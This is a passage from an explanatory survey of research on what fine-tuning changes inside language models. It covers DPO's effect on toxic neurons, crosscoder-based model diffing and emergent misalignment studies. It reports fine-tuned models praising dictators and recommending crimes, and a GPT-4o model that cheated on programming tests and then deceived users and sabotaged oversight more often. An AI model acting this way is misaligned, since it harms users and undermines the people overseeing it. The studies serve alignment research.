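The rest came from slight changes in neurons throughout the MLPs. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons pushed the activations less towards toxicity and the others pushed them more, so the improvement was the net effect of changes that largely cancelled out. Neurons whose value vectors point towards toxicity tended to become less active, and those pointing the opposite way tended to become more active.

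When Yang and colleagues patched all the neurons that helped reduce toxicity, toxicity in GPT-2 Medium fell to 0.139, well below DPO's result. In Llama 3.1 8B it fell to 0.278, slightly above DPO's 0.241. Beating DPO this way is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers left out all the neurons that increased toxicity. The patched models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences also overlapped less with the real text.

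The earlier experiment, in which a few neurons brought the toxicity back, is consistent with this, because making toxic neurons more active will add toxic words regardless of how DPO removed them. Hase and colleagues found the same gap between where a model stores a fact and where an edit can change it. The toxic value vectors do remain in the model, as the first study found, but DPO doesn't work mainly by suppressing them. A developer therefore can't check whether safety training is intact by watching a few toxic neurons.

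These models also differ from the letter-counting ones, in which fine-tuning changed a handful of neurons. Lee and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from DPO's comparison with the frozen copy, which discourages large changes and so produces many small ones instead. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such comparison. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by training the same model on the same data with and without the comparison.

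### Whether reasoning training adds abilities

The gains in these experiments were modest. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train models on long mathematical and programming problems, rewarding each correct answer. The gains can be much larger, which makes it more tempting to say that training has created something new.

But gains at each step multiply, as in the earlier example of answers that count only if every token is right. On a problem with ten independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 50% to 90% raises the success rate on the whole problem from about 0.1% to 35%, without requiring anything new in the trained model.

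Researchers can look for hidden abilities of this kind by giving the original model many attempts. With a thousand attempts, the original model in the example has a 62% chance of solving the problem at least once. If it eventually solves the same problems as the trained model, then training has mainly made good solutions more frequent. The test works badly on multiple-choice questions because enough guesses will always include the right answer. Repeated failures also don't prove that the original model lacks the ability.

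One reason to expect reinforcement learning to strengthen existing abilities, at least early on, is that it has to start from solutions the model already finds occasionally. If the model never solves a problem, every attempt gets the same reward, so training has no attempt to favour. But the model changes as it trains, and can later solve problems that were out of reach at first. A long run could therefore build up abilities in stages, and it would be misleading to say that the original model had them all along.

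Counting attempts doesn't show which mechanisms produce the solutions, but researchers could investigate this with cross-model patching, as in the experiment with the boxes. If patching activations from the trained model's heads into the original model improves its performance, the two models probably share a mechanism. If it doesn't, the trained model may have learned a new mechanism, or it may represent the same information along different directions.

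### Comparing two models feature by feature

These studies all began with a behaviour to explain. A developer who has just fine-tuned a model may want to know more broadly what else has changed. Model diffing tries to find out by comparing the internals of two related models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this may be easier than explaining a whole model, because fine-tuning uses far less compute than pre-training and should change the model less.

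One method trains a sparse autoencoder on differences. The researcher runs both models on the same text, subtracts one activation from the other at each token,

$$\Delta h(x) = h_{\text{tuned}}(x) - h_{\text{base}}(x),$$

and trains the autoencoder on the results. If both models represent French in the same way, French cancels out and takes up no room in the dictionary. The features that remain describe what changed, and researchers have used them to explain particular differences in behaviour between a base model and its chat version. But a difference of this kind can be ambiguous. The same vector could mean that one feature became stronger or that an opposing one became weaker. Subtraction also makes sense only if directions have kept roughly the same meaning, which is plausible for a lightly fine-tuned model and much less so for two models with separate pre-training.

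Stage-wise diffing starts with a dictionary trained on the original model and continues training it on activations from the fine-tuned one. Each feature keeps its index, so a researcher can measure how far its direction has turned. If the dictionary is trained first on the original model's activations on the new text, and then on the fine-tuned model's, the researcher can tell which features moved because the text changed and which moved because the weights did. Directions may also move a little because training continued, so the method needs a control in which neither the text nor the model changes.

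The crosscoder, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a single dictionary on both models at once. Its encoder takes in the two activations and produces one list of feature strengths, $f_j(x)$. Each model then has its own decoder:

$$\hat h_{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b_{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h_{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b_{\text{chat}}.$$

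So feature $j$ has the same strength in both models on a given text, but it has one direction in the base model and another in the chat model. If only the chat model has the feature, the base decoder has no use for it, and the vector $d_j^{\text{base}}$ should shrink towards zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right).$$

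The score is 0.5 when the base and chat vectors have equal length. If the base vector has length 0.02 and the chat vector has length 1.0, the score is $\tfrac12(1+0.98) = 0.99$. Researchers call a feature chat-only if it scores above 0.9, base-only if it scores below 0.1, and shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6, so a feature that scores 0.99 looks like one that fine-tuning created.

### Why a chat-only feature may not be new

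Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, and it labelled 3,176 features as chat-only. Most of them turned out not to be specific to the chat model. The fault lies in the penalty that keeps the dictionary sparse,

$$\lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right),$$

which can go wrong in two ways.

The penalty can erase a feature from the model where it is weaker. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, with $f_j = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$. As in a standard sparse autoencoder, the penalty subtracts $\lambda/2$, or 0.5, from each strength, stopping at zero. That leaves a vector of length 0.5 for the chat model and length 0 for the base model. The relative norm is then 1, the highest possible score, even though the base model also has the concept. Minder's team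 call this complete shrinkage.

The penalty can also split a shared feature into two. For a single feature with a length of 1 in both models, the penalty is $1 + 1 = 2$ when the feature is active at strength 1. It is also $1 + 1 = 2$ for a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are always active together. Because the penalties are equal, the crosscoder sometimes learns the pair instead, and a researcher who looks only at the chat-only half will think it is new. The team call this latent decoupling. They found chat-only and base-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction, as a split would produce.

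To find the false cases, the researchers measure how much of a supposedly chat-only feature is present in each model's activations. They choose the number $\beta_j$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \left\lVert \beta_j f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h(x_i) \right\rVert^2,$$

first with the base model's activations as $h$ and then with the chat model's, and divide the first result by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.4.

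They can also compute the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses. Shrinkage raises the ratio for the missing part. In the example, the crosscoder misses 0.4 in the base model and 0.5 in the chat model, a ratio of 0.8. A split feature raises the ratio for the reconstructed part, because other base features rebuild the concept. The researchers accepted a feature as chat-specific only if the ratio was below 0.2 for the missing part and below 0.5 for the reconstructed part.

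They then replaced the crosscoder's sparsity penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text. Without the penalty, training no longer pushes short base vectors to zero. Splitting a feature is also wasteful, because it takes up two places instead of one. In this crosscoder, most of the chat-only features passed both checks, and the relative norm agreed well with the more careful ratios. The team saw similar effects in Llama 3 chat models and in models trained by reinforcement learning for reasoning and medical knowledge. Researchers who use the older kind of crosscoder should therefore check for these errors before claiming to have found new features in a reasoning model.

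### What the chat model gained

A feature can be specific to the chat model without affecting what the model writes. Minder and colleagues tested for such an effect by adding chat features to the base model's activations halfway through the network and running the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They used the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, to measure how far the predictions still were from the chat model's own.

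Adding all the features closed 78% of the gap over roughly the first nine tokens of a response, where the two models differ most. The researchers then compared the higher-ranked and lower-ranked halves of the features that the revised crosscoder had ranked as most chat-specific. The higher half closed 50% of the early gap and the lower half only 6%, so the ranking does identify features that matter. In the older crosscoder, the features with the highest relative norms did no better than those with lower ones.

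Over whole responses, adding the features closed 59% of the gap. The researchers closed slightly more of it when they instead added the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. The dictionary therefore misses much of what makes the chat model different, and a list of chat-only features covers only some of the changes.

Many of the features in the list are easy to interpret. One is active when a user says something false, and another when a user asks about the model's own feelings. Others respond to how long an answer the user wants. Refusal involves several features, including one for requests for harmful instructions and another for offensive stereotypes, a distinction that a single refusal direction would hide.

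About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. When the researchers used the chat model's activations at those markers and the base model's everywhere else, the predictions came about as close to the chat model's as they did with the top half of the features. The model may collect information at these markers about what kind of answer to give. Some of these features may simply reflect the format, since the base model presumably saw few such markers in pre-training.

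### Features that move

Even a feature that passes all the checks may not be new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't show whether fine-tuning created a feature or changed when an existing one is active. Suppose the base model has a feature for dangerous chemicals that is active on news reports, and the chat model uses the same direction mostly for requests. The crosscoder gives each feature a single strength that both models share, so it can't represent this as one feature with two patterns of activity, and it may use a separate feature for the chat model.

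Rotation causes a similar problem. The ratio test measures how much of the chat model's direction is present in the base model. If fine-tuning rotates a concept's direction by an angle $\theta$ without changing its strength, the ratio is $\cos\theta$. That is 0.5 at 60 degrees and 0 at 90 degrees, so a concept that both models represent equally strongly can look completely new. Barez and colleagues warn that feature drift during training can produce false positives in model diffing for this reason.

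The relative norm can also fail in the opposite direction. It compares only the lengths of the two vectors, so a feature that has turned by 90 degrees still scores 0.5 and counts as shared. Researchers can catch this by also measuring the angle between the vectors. If a feature seems new, they can check by training a probe for the same concept on the base model. If the probe works, the information was already there, and fine-tuning has changed how the model stores or uses it.

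### Simpler comparisons

A crosscoder is a lot of work if the change is obvious. The simplest alternative is to average the differences in activations over many texts,

$$\delta = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \left[h_{\text{tuned}}(x_i) - h_{\text{base}}(x_i)\right],$$

and study that single direction, for example by steering the original model with it or checking which words it promotes. This suits fine-tuning that pushes most activations the same way. When Lee and colleagues plotted GPT-2 Medium's activations along the average difference before and after DPO, nearly every prompt had shifted consistently in one direction. But an average loses any change that cancels out. If fine-tuning makes a model more cautious about medicine and equally less cautious about finance, the average may show no change in caution at all.

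Researchers can also compare the two models without access to their internals. They give both models the same prompts, ask a third language model to describe how the answers differ, and then test those descriptions on new prompts. Anyone can check the resulting claims about behaviour. This approach is a sensible baseline for any internal method, because finding a feature called "gives shorter answers" adds little if someone reading a hundred answers would have noticed the same thing. It works less well for rare behaviour, which may not appear in the answers at all.

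Goodfire's *model diff amplification* makes rare behaviour easier to find. Goodfire, an interpretability company, compares the scores that the two models give to each possible next token and exaggerates the difference:

$$s_{\text{amplified}} = s_{\text{tuned}} + \alpha\left(s_{\text{tuned}} - s_{\text{base}}\right).$$

If fine-tuning has raised a token's score from 0 to 2 and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the amplified score is 2.6. The change is small for one token but adds up over a long answer. In one experiment, Goodfire fine-tuned a model on data in which 5% of the examples were bad medical advice. When asked an unrelated question about a marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts. With amplification, it did so once in 30. A developer who read 100 ordinary answers would have about a 1% chance of seeing a harmful one, compared with about 97% for 100 amplified answers.

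The amplified rate doesn't show how often the real model will misbehave, because it comes from a model with exaggerated scores that nobody will use. The method helps developers decide what to test. They can then estimate the real rate with ordinary sampling, or look for the mechanism with a crosscoder.

### Suppressing knowledge or never teaching it

If fine-tuning usually leaves old abilities in place, it is a poor way to remove dangerous ones. Biderman and colleagues report that safety fine-tuning can fail when a request is phrased unusually or written in a less common language, and that further fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken it. We would expect this last failure if safety fine-tuning adds a wrapper. A developer who fine-tunes the model for an unrelated purpose may overwrite the small addition that suppressed the old behaviour, without intending to or noticing.

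The alternative is to keep the knowledge out of the training data. Jain and colleagues made a small comparison of the two approaches using models that write children's stories. They trained some models on stories that included plot twists and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. Another model never saw a story with a twist in pre-training. The researchers then taught all of them to write twists. The table compares one of the suppressed models with the model that had never seen any:

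| Steps of training on twists | Stories with a twist, suppressed model | Stories with a twist, model that never saw any |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

A behavioural test could not have distinguished these models at the start, but after 30 steps the suppressed model had recovered most of its ability while the other was still learning. Nearly all the percentages in the study are consistent with samples of only 16 stories, so they are rough. The loss is stronger evidence, because in the suppressed models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the comparison models never reached. Probes also found that the suppressed models' activations still contained information about twists, especially after fine-tuning with a low learning rate.

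O'Brien and colleagues' experiment with biological hazards, described earlier, tested filtering at a much larger scale. Barez and colleagues report that the team trained three models on 550 billion tokens filtered in different ways. Such controlled changes to pre-training data are rare at this size because each one requires a new training run. Fine-tuning did not easily restore the missing knowledge, which makes sense because further training has to teach filtered facts from the beginning, while it only has to undo a small shift to restore a suppressed ability.

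Filtering has its own weaknesses. A filter that catches 99% of 100,000 relevant documents still lets 1,000 through, which may be enough for the model to learn the facts repeated most often. A stricter filter will also remove useful biology. The developer has to choose what to leave out before pre-training begins, and can't change that choice without training again. A model that lacks a fact can still use it if a user puts it in the prompt or a search tool returns it, because the model can copy and combine information from its context without having learned it before.

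Subjects are also much easier to filter out than tendencies. Text about a particular pathogen is fairly easy to recognise, but flattery and dishonesty occur in novels, court records, advice columns and ordinary conversation. A model that had never read about lying would also be bad at recognising it. Some knowledge is dangerous only in certain situations. A hospital's AI assistant has to know which doses of a drug are lethal, but should refuse to help someone who wants to poison a relative. Filtering cannot teach a model to do this, because it needs the knowledge and has to learn when to use it.

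## Emergent misalignment, a fine-tuning effect studied from several sides

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They have since studied it with most of the methods described so far, so it is a good case for comparing what they can learn from each.

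### What behavioural tests established

Betley's team asked the model open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second language model gave each answer separate scores from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had selected, and 6% on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance.

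As a control, Betley's team fine-tuned on the same insecure code but changed the requests to ask for it as material for a security course. Most of the misalignment disappeared, so the effect depends on the apparent reason for writing the flawed code as well as on the code itself. Nadaf could not reproduce this contrast in the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Models fine-tuned on the insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for those fine-tuned on the educational version.

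In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the original effect at OpenAI and found that it isn't specific to code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and had GPT-4o write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer, but not on correct ones, caused broad misalignment. One model fine-tuned on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

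A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version, so the effect isn't just a loss of safety training. Reinforcement learning also produced it in o3-mini, a reasoning model, when training rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so the model can't have picked up malice from the wording of someone else's answers.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw no strong sign of misalignment when they gave their fine-tuned models a standard set of harmful requests. Emergent misalignment mainly produces harmful answers to harmless questions, whereas weakened safety training makes a model comply with harmful requests.

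Researchers could make these findings without access to any model's internals, by fine-tuning models and scoring their answers. But the rates of misalignment are much less certain than the effect itself. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the rate changes substantially when a different judge or threshold is used to score the same answers, and that the usual test doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) scored 200 answers by hand, and their scores had a rank correlation of only 0.60 with the judge's. Rates are therefore safer to compare within one study than between studies.

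### Features for bad characters

Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from a middle layer of GPT-4o to find out why a model that learns to write insecure code also recommends crimes. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions and picked the 1,000 features whose average activity rose most after fine-tuning. Then they steered the original model with each of these features and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

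The strongest of the ten features was a "toxic persona" feature. It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get around a chatbot's rules by asking it to play a character. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

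Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns to imitate many characters in pre-training. Wrong medical advice is more likely to come from a malicious or sarcastic character, so making the features for such characters more active lowers the loss in fine-tuning. The same features affect answers on other subjects, so the bad behaviour spreads. Some of the reasoning models produced written reasoning that mentioned a "bad boy persona". This explanation fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuning often strengthens mechanisms a model already has.

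Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared each misaligned model with one they had fine-tuned on correct answers in the same field, so that changes due to the field would cancel out. Fine-tuning again strengthened features for manipulation, sarcasm and uncensored characters. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one such feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

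Only about a fifth of the 126 selected features could cause misalignment, but this was far more than chance. In three of the models, the selected features caused misaligned answers 2 to 5% of the time on average, compared with at most 0.2% for random features from the same lists. Strengthening features that fine-tuning had weakened reduced misalignment. For example, strengthening a feature for the assistant's role lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7% in a Llama model fine-tuned on bad medical advice.

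A feature's rise in activity did not predict how well it worked for steering. The features that best caused misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently remove it from the fine-tuned models. Steering can therefore misalign a model through a different mechanism than fine-tuning.

### One shared direction or several

Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism without a sparse autoencoder. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo's team averaged a fine-tuned model's activations over misaligned answers and over aligned ones, then subtracted one average from the other. Adding the resulting direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it reduced misalignment in many different misaligned models. Directions from models trained on different data were also very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, which suggested that the models had all learned much the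 same thing.

Li and colleagues found that the similarity depends on the data. In Olmo 3.1 32B, an open model, the average cosine was 0.77 between the directions from bad medical and financial advice, but −0.04, almost a right angle, between those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%.

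The format of the data seems to be part of the reason. Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same, and found that the code versions caused 52.5% less misalignment on average. The medical, financial and sports data sets that many studies use all consist of requests for advice, so agreement between models trained on them is weak evidence for a universal direction.

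The same limitation applies to the work of Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on these three data sets and ranked the attention heads in each version by how far their outputs moved the original model's activations in the misaligned direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three versions. The researchers then replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with the original model's outputs while it wrote its answers:

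| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | With the top five heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

This is good evidence that the heads matter, although the test used only nine prompts. Many misaligned answers remained in the medical version, so these heads aren't the whole mechanism. Testing a version fine-tuned on insecure code would show whether models with different misaligned directions rely on the same heads.

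### When the change happens

Turner and colleagues (2025) made emergent misalignment easier to study by producing it in small models with very little training machinery. They could do this by adding a single rank-one adapter, which leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and learns two vectors, $a$ and $b$:

$$W' = W + b a^\top.$$

With so few numbers to follow, researchers can watch how the vectors turn during training. Let $v_t$ be one of the vectors at step $t$. The measure is

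$$\cos\left(v_{t-5}-v_t,\; v_{t+5}-v_t\right),$$

which is −1 if the vector keeps moving in a straight line, 0 if it makes a right-angled turn and +1 if it goes back the way it came. Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour, with a matching signal inside the adapter.

Rao and colleagues repeated this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice. The model became misaligned, and the measure spiked at about step 200, but the spike didn't coincide with the change in the model's answers. When they then alternated between good and bad advice, the measure rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was getting better or worse. This internal measure therefore doesn't reliably indicate when misalignment begins, at least in this setting.

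Nadaf looked for emergent misalignment at the first training step. He collected pairs of answers to unrelated questions, one aligned and one misaligned, and calculated how that step would change the model's preference between them. In 69% of the groups of prompts, the step on insecure code favoured the misaligned answers slightly more than the step on the educational version did. But a step on ordinary, harmless conversation favoured them even more. The difference between the two code data sets shows that the code's stated purpose has an early effect, but a shift towards misaligned answers at the first step isn't by itself a warning sign.

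### Why a general change may be easier to learn

The rank-one adapter also gives a simple picture of how a narrow lesson could spread. On an input $x$, it changes the matrix's output by

$$\Delta y = b\,(a \cdot x).$$

The vector $b$ determines what the adapter adds, and $a$ determines how much of it each input gets. Suppose $a \cdot x$ is 1 for medical questions and 0.6 for questions about money. Then questions about money get 60% of what the adapter adds for medical questions. To keep the change within medicine, $a$ would have to respond only to medical questions. Training only on medical questions doesn't discourage the change from spreading, because answers on other subjects don't affect the loss.

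Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) give a similar explanation in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They found that fine-tuning shifted the activations for training questions and unrelated questions in similar directions. The shifts were more similar for unrelated questions whose activations had overlapped more with those of the training questions before fine-tuning. They also cite a later paper by Soligo and colleagues (2026), which found that a general misaligned solution is more efficient and more stable than a narrow one.

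Zhang and colleagues tried to reach a narrow solution by changing how the learning rate rose and fell during training. In general, the better a model learned the bad financial advice, the more misaligned it became elsewhere. When one run did better than another on both training loss and broad alignment, it scored at most about 2 points out of 100 higher for alignment on their 320 harmfulness questions. This comparison needed only losses and scored answers. It doesn't rule out a narrow solution, because they changed only the learning rate and not, for example, the mix of subjects in the data.

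### Forecasting which answers will change

Fine-tuning does not affect all questions equally, and Li and colleagues could partly predict the differences before it began. They ran the original model on the fine-tuning prompts and averaged the activations to get a centre, $\mu$. For each test prompt, they then calculated the distance

$$d(x) = 1 - \cos\left(h(x), \mu\right).$$

After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the centre tended to get more harmful answers. The average rank correlation was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. For the advice data sets, open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the centre, so open-endedness may account for some of the correlation. It did not explain the result for insecure code.

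Several other studies offer signals that might warn a developer:

| Signal | What the researcher needs | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the training prompts (Li and colleagues) | The original model's activations | Rank correlation of −0.73 with harmfulness | Averages prompts in groups of up to 20 and uses the best layer |
| Activations for the test question (Zhang and colleagues) | The original model's activations and some scores from after fine-tuning | Explains 20 to 50% of the variation between questions | Someone has to fine-tune and test a model first |
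| Effect of the first training step (Nadaf) | Gradients | Correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with later changes in preference | Mostly shows which questions are easy to shift in any direction |
| Toxic persona feature (Wang and colleagues) | A sparse autoencoder and the fine-tuned model | Rises when 5% of the data is bad | Researchers chose it after seeing the misalignment |

The toxic persona feature became more active in some models that scored 0% for misalignment on the standard behavioural test. This happened when 5% of the training answers were bad, while misaligned answers appeared when the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. It also happened in a GPT-4o model that had learned to cheat on programming tests, and other behavioural tests found that this model deceived users and sabotaged oversight more often. Increased activity in the feature was therefore a reason to run further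 behavioural tests.

Developers can monitor a character trait without a sparse autoencoder by using persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can build these vectors automatically from a plain-language description of the trait. For "evil", they instruct the model to be evil and then to be kind, and take the difference between its average activations under each instruction, much as MacDiarmid and colleagues built their backdoor probe. Developers can track how far a model's activations move along this direction during fine-tuning, or subtract a multiple of it afterwards to suppress the trait. They can also use it to flag training examples before training, as in the shortcuts that Kowal and colleagues tested. Like a probe, the method requires someone to name the trait first.

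### Whether the model acquires a persona

Li and colleagues also use distance to argue against the persona explanation. They told four models to be evil in the system prompt, or showed them eight evil answers as examples. The models became harmful, but in a different pattern from fine-tuned models. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.08 with the instruction and +0.43 with the examples, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code.

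This rules out the idea that fine-tuning switches the whole model to one evil character. It is less damaging to Wang and colleagues' explanation, because they found several features and showed that different training data activates them to different degrees. Fine-tuning on wrong medical advice could strengthen a malicious persona mainly on prompts that resemble requests for medical advice. Distance from the training data would then predict where the bad behaviour appears, and the features would indicate what kind it is. Nobody has yet shown how a prompt's closeness to the training data activates a particular persona feature, which would connect the two explanations.

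Nadaf's experiments support the view that the relevant directions exist before fine-tuning. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answers after two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions for each of four fields, and these sets overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones would. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Because the model was already instruction-tuned, the results don't show whether the directions formed in pre-training or later.

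### Preventing and reversing the change

Nadaf also removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing random directions made no difference. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the fine-tuning data. The experiment shows that this training depended on the directions, but not that a developer could prevent the broad misalignment while keeping the narrow behaviour. Removing the directions from the weight updates rather than the activations had no effect, and three attempts to edit the weights after training did not reduce the model's misalignment.

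Ordinary further training seems to work much better. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, but left the model more likely to write insecure code. So good examples from another field may suppress the broad effect without undoing what caused it.

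At first, Rao and colleagues found that about 40 examples of good financial advice realigned their model, and that further training on bad advice no longer misaligned it. Then they noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. They used a different model and different data from Wang and colleagues, so this doesn't refute the GPT-4o result, but it does mean such experiments should control for length.

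### Tracing the effect to training examples

Kowal and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, showed that removing high-scoring examples and retraining can reduce emergent misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that ordinary influence functions can also find examples that raise or lower it. The most influential examples differed between models, so a list made for one may not work for another. Influence scores correlated somewhat with how wrong and how assertive an answer was, but choosing examples by those qualities worked less well than choosing them by influence. The study did not explain why the influential examples had the effect they did.

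Vetter and colleagues instead asked where the persona features came from. The companies behind the four models don't disclose their pre-training data, so the researchers searched a million documents from a public collection for text that activated the features. They found stories about villains, accounts of domination and a lot of sarcastic opinion writing. Such documents may have taught the models these features, but confirming this would require a new pre-training run with documents of this kind added or removed.

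Fine-tuning on the documents did not reliably cause misalignment. Even after the researchers cleaned them up and paired them with suitable requests, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that was incoherent 32% of the time. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini generated from the same documents raised the highest rate to 10.4%, with less incoherence. The same procedure with random documents gave 4.0% in the same model, so the content contributed as well as the form.

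Zhang and colleagues, however, did produce broad misalignment by fine-tuning models on human writing. They used real chemistry questions from an online forum, paired with either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers. Both sets caused misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. Their examples were already questions and answers, unlike Vetter's documents, which might explain the different results. It is odd, though, that even the most upvoted answers caused misalignment.

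Wang and colleagues may have seen the same thing. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written data, harmless data sets caused almost as much misalignment as bad ones, and nearly all of it disappeared once they excluded models that had become incoherent. They concluded that this was probably not emergent misalignment. Applying the same coherence limit to the chemistry models would help settle whether human writing can cause emergent misalignment or only damages the model in a way that looks similar.

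## General laws of learning and what they add to mechanisms

A circuit explains a model that already exists. Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 Small finds an indirect object, but nobody could use their circuit to calculate how accurate a model ten times larger would be. A law of learning leaves out nearly everything about how a particular model works, but it lets researchers calculate some quantity, such as the loss, for a model they have not trained yet.

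### Predicting the loss

The best-known laws are scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, its training data or the compute that goes into training it. For a model with $N$ weights, the simplest version is

$$L(N) = C N^{-\alpha}.$$

Researchers estimate the constants $C$ and $\alpha$ from small models and then extrapolate to larger ones. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues measured an $\alpha$ of about 0.083 in Pythia, a family of open language models. Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.076 in 2020. With the Pythia exponent, a tenfold increase in the number of weights multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.083}$, or about 0.83. If a model with 10 million weights has a loss of 4.0 and one with 100 million has a loss of 3.3, a model with a billion should have a loss of about 2.7. Halving the loss would take about 4,200 times as many weights.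 More careful versions add a constant for the loss that remains because text can't be predicted perfectly.

Biderman and colleagues call this a rare case in which AI researchers predict a result before training instead of describing it afterwards. Developers use scaling laws to plan training runs and to notice early when one is going worse than predicted. Researchers have also extended the predictions to benchmark scores, with some success.

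But a scaling law is only a curve fitted to measurements. The largest Pythia model in the study, with 6.4 billion weights, did not fit the curve, and Michaud and colleagues left it out when they estimated the exponent. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) say that nobody yet knows why the loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent. A theory that derived the exponent from the data and the architecture might also predict where the loss will depart from the power law.

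The other weakness is that the loss is an average over every kind of text, so we can't tell from a forecast of 2.7 whether the model will be able to add. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper lists 137 such abilities, according to *Emergence* (2025).

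### How a smooth loss can hide abrupt learning

Michaud and colleagues propose the quantisation model as one explanation of why loss falls smoothly while some abilities appear suddenly. They suppose that a language model learns a huge number of separate skills and facts, called quanta, and either has each one or lacks it. Models learn the most useful quanta first. How often quanta are useful follows a power law, so a few help all the time and a great many help only rarely.

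A simple case shows how this works. Suppose skill $k$ is the one that matters for a fraction

$$p_k = \frac{1}{k(k+1)}$$

of all predictions. That is half of them for the first skill, a sixth for the second and a twelfth for the third. Each prediction depends on exactly one skill, and costs a loss of 1 if the model lacks the skill and 0 if it has it. Because $p_k = \frac1k - \frac{1}{k+1}$, nearly everything cancels when we add up the skills the model has not learned:

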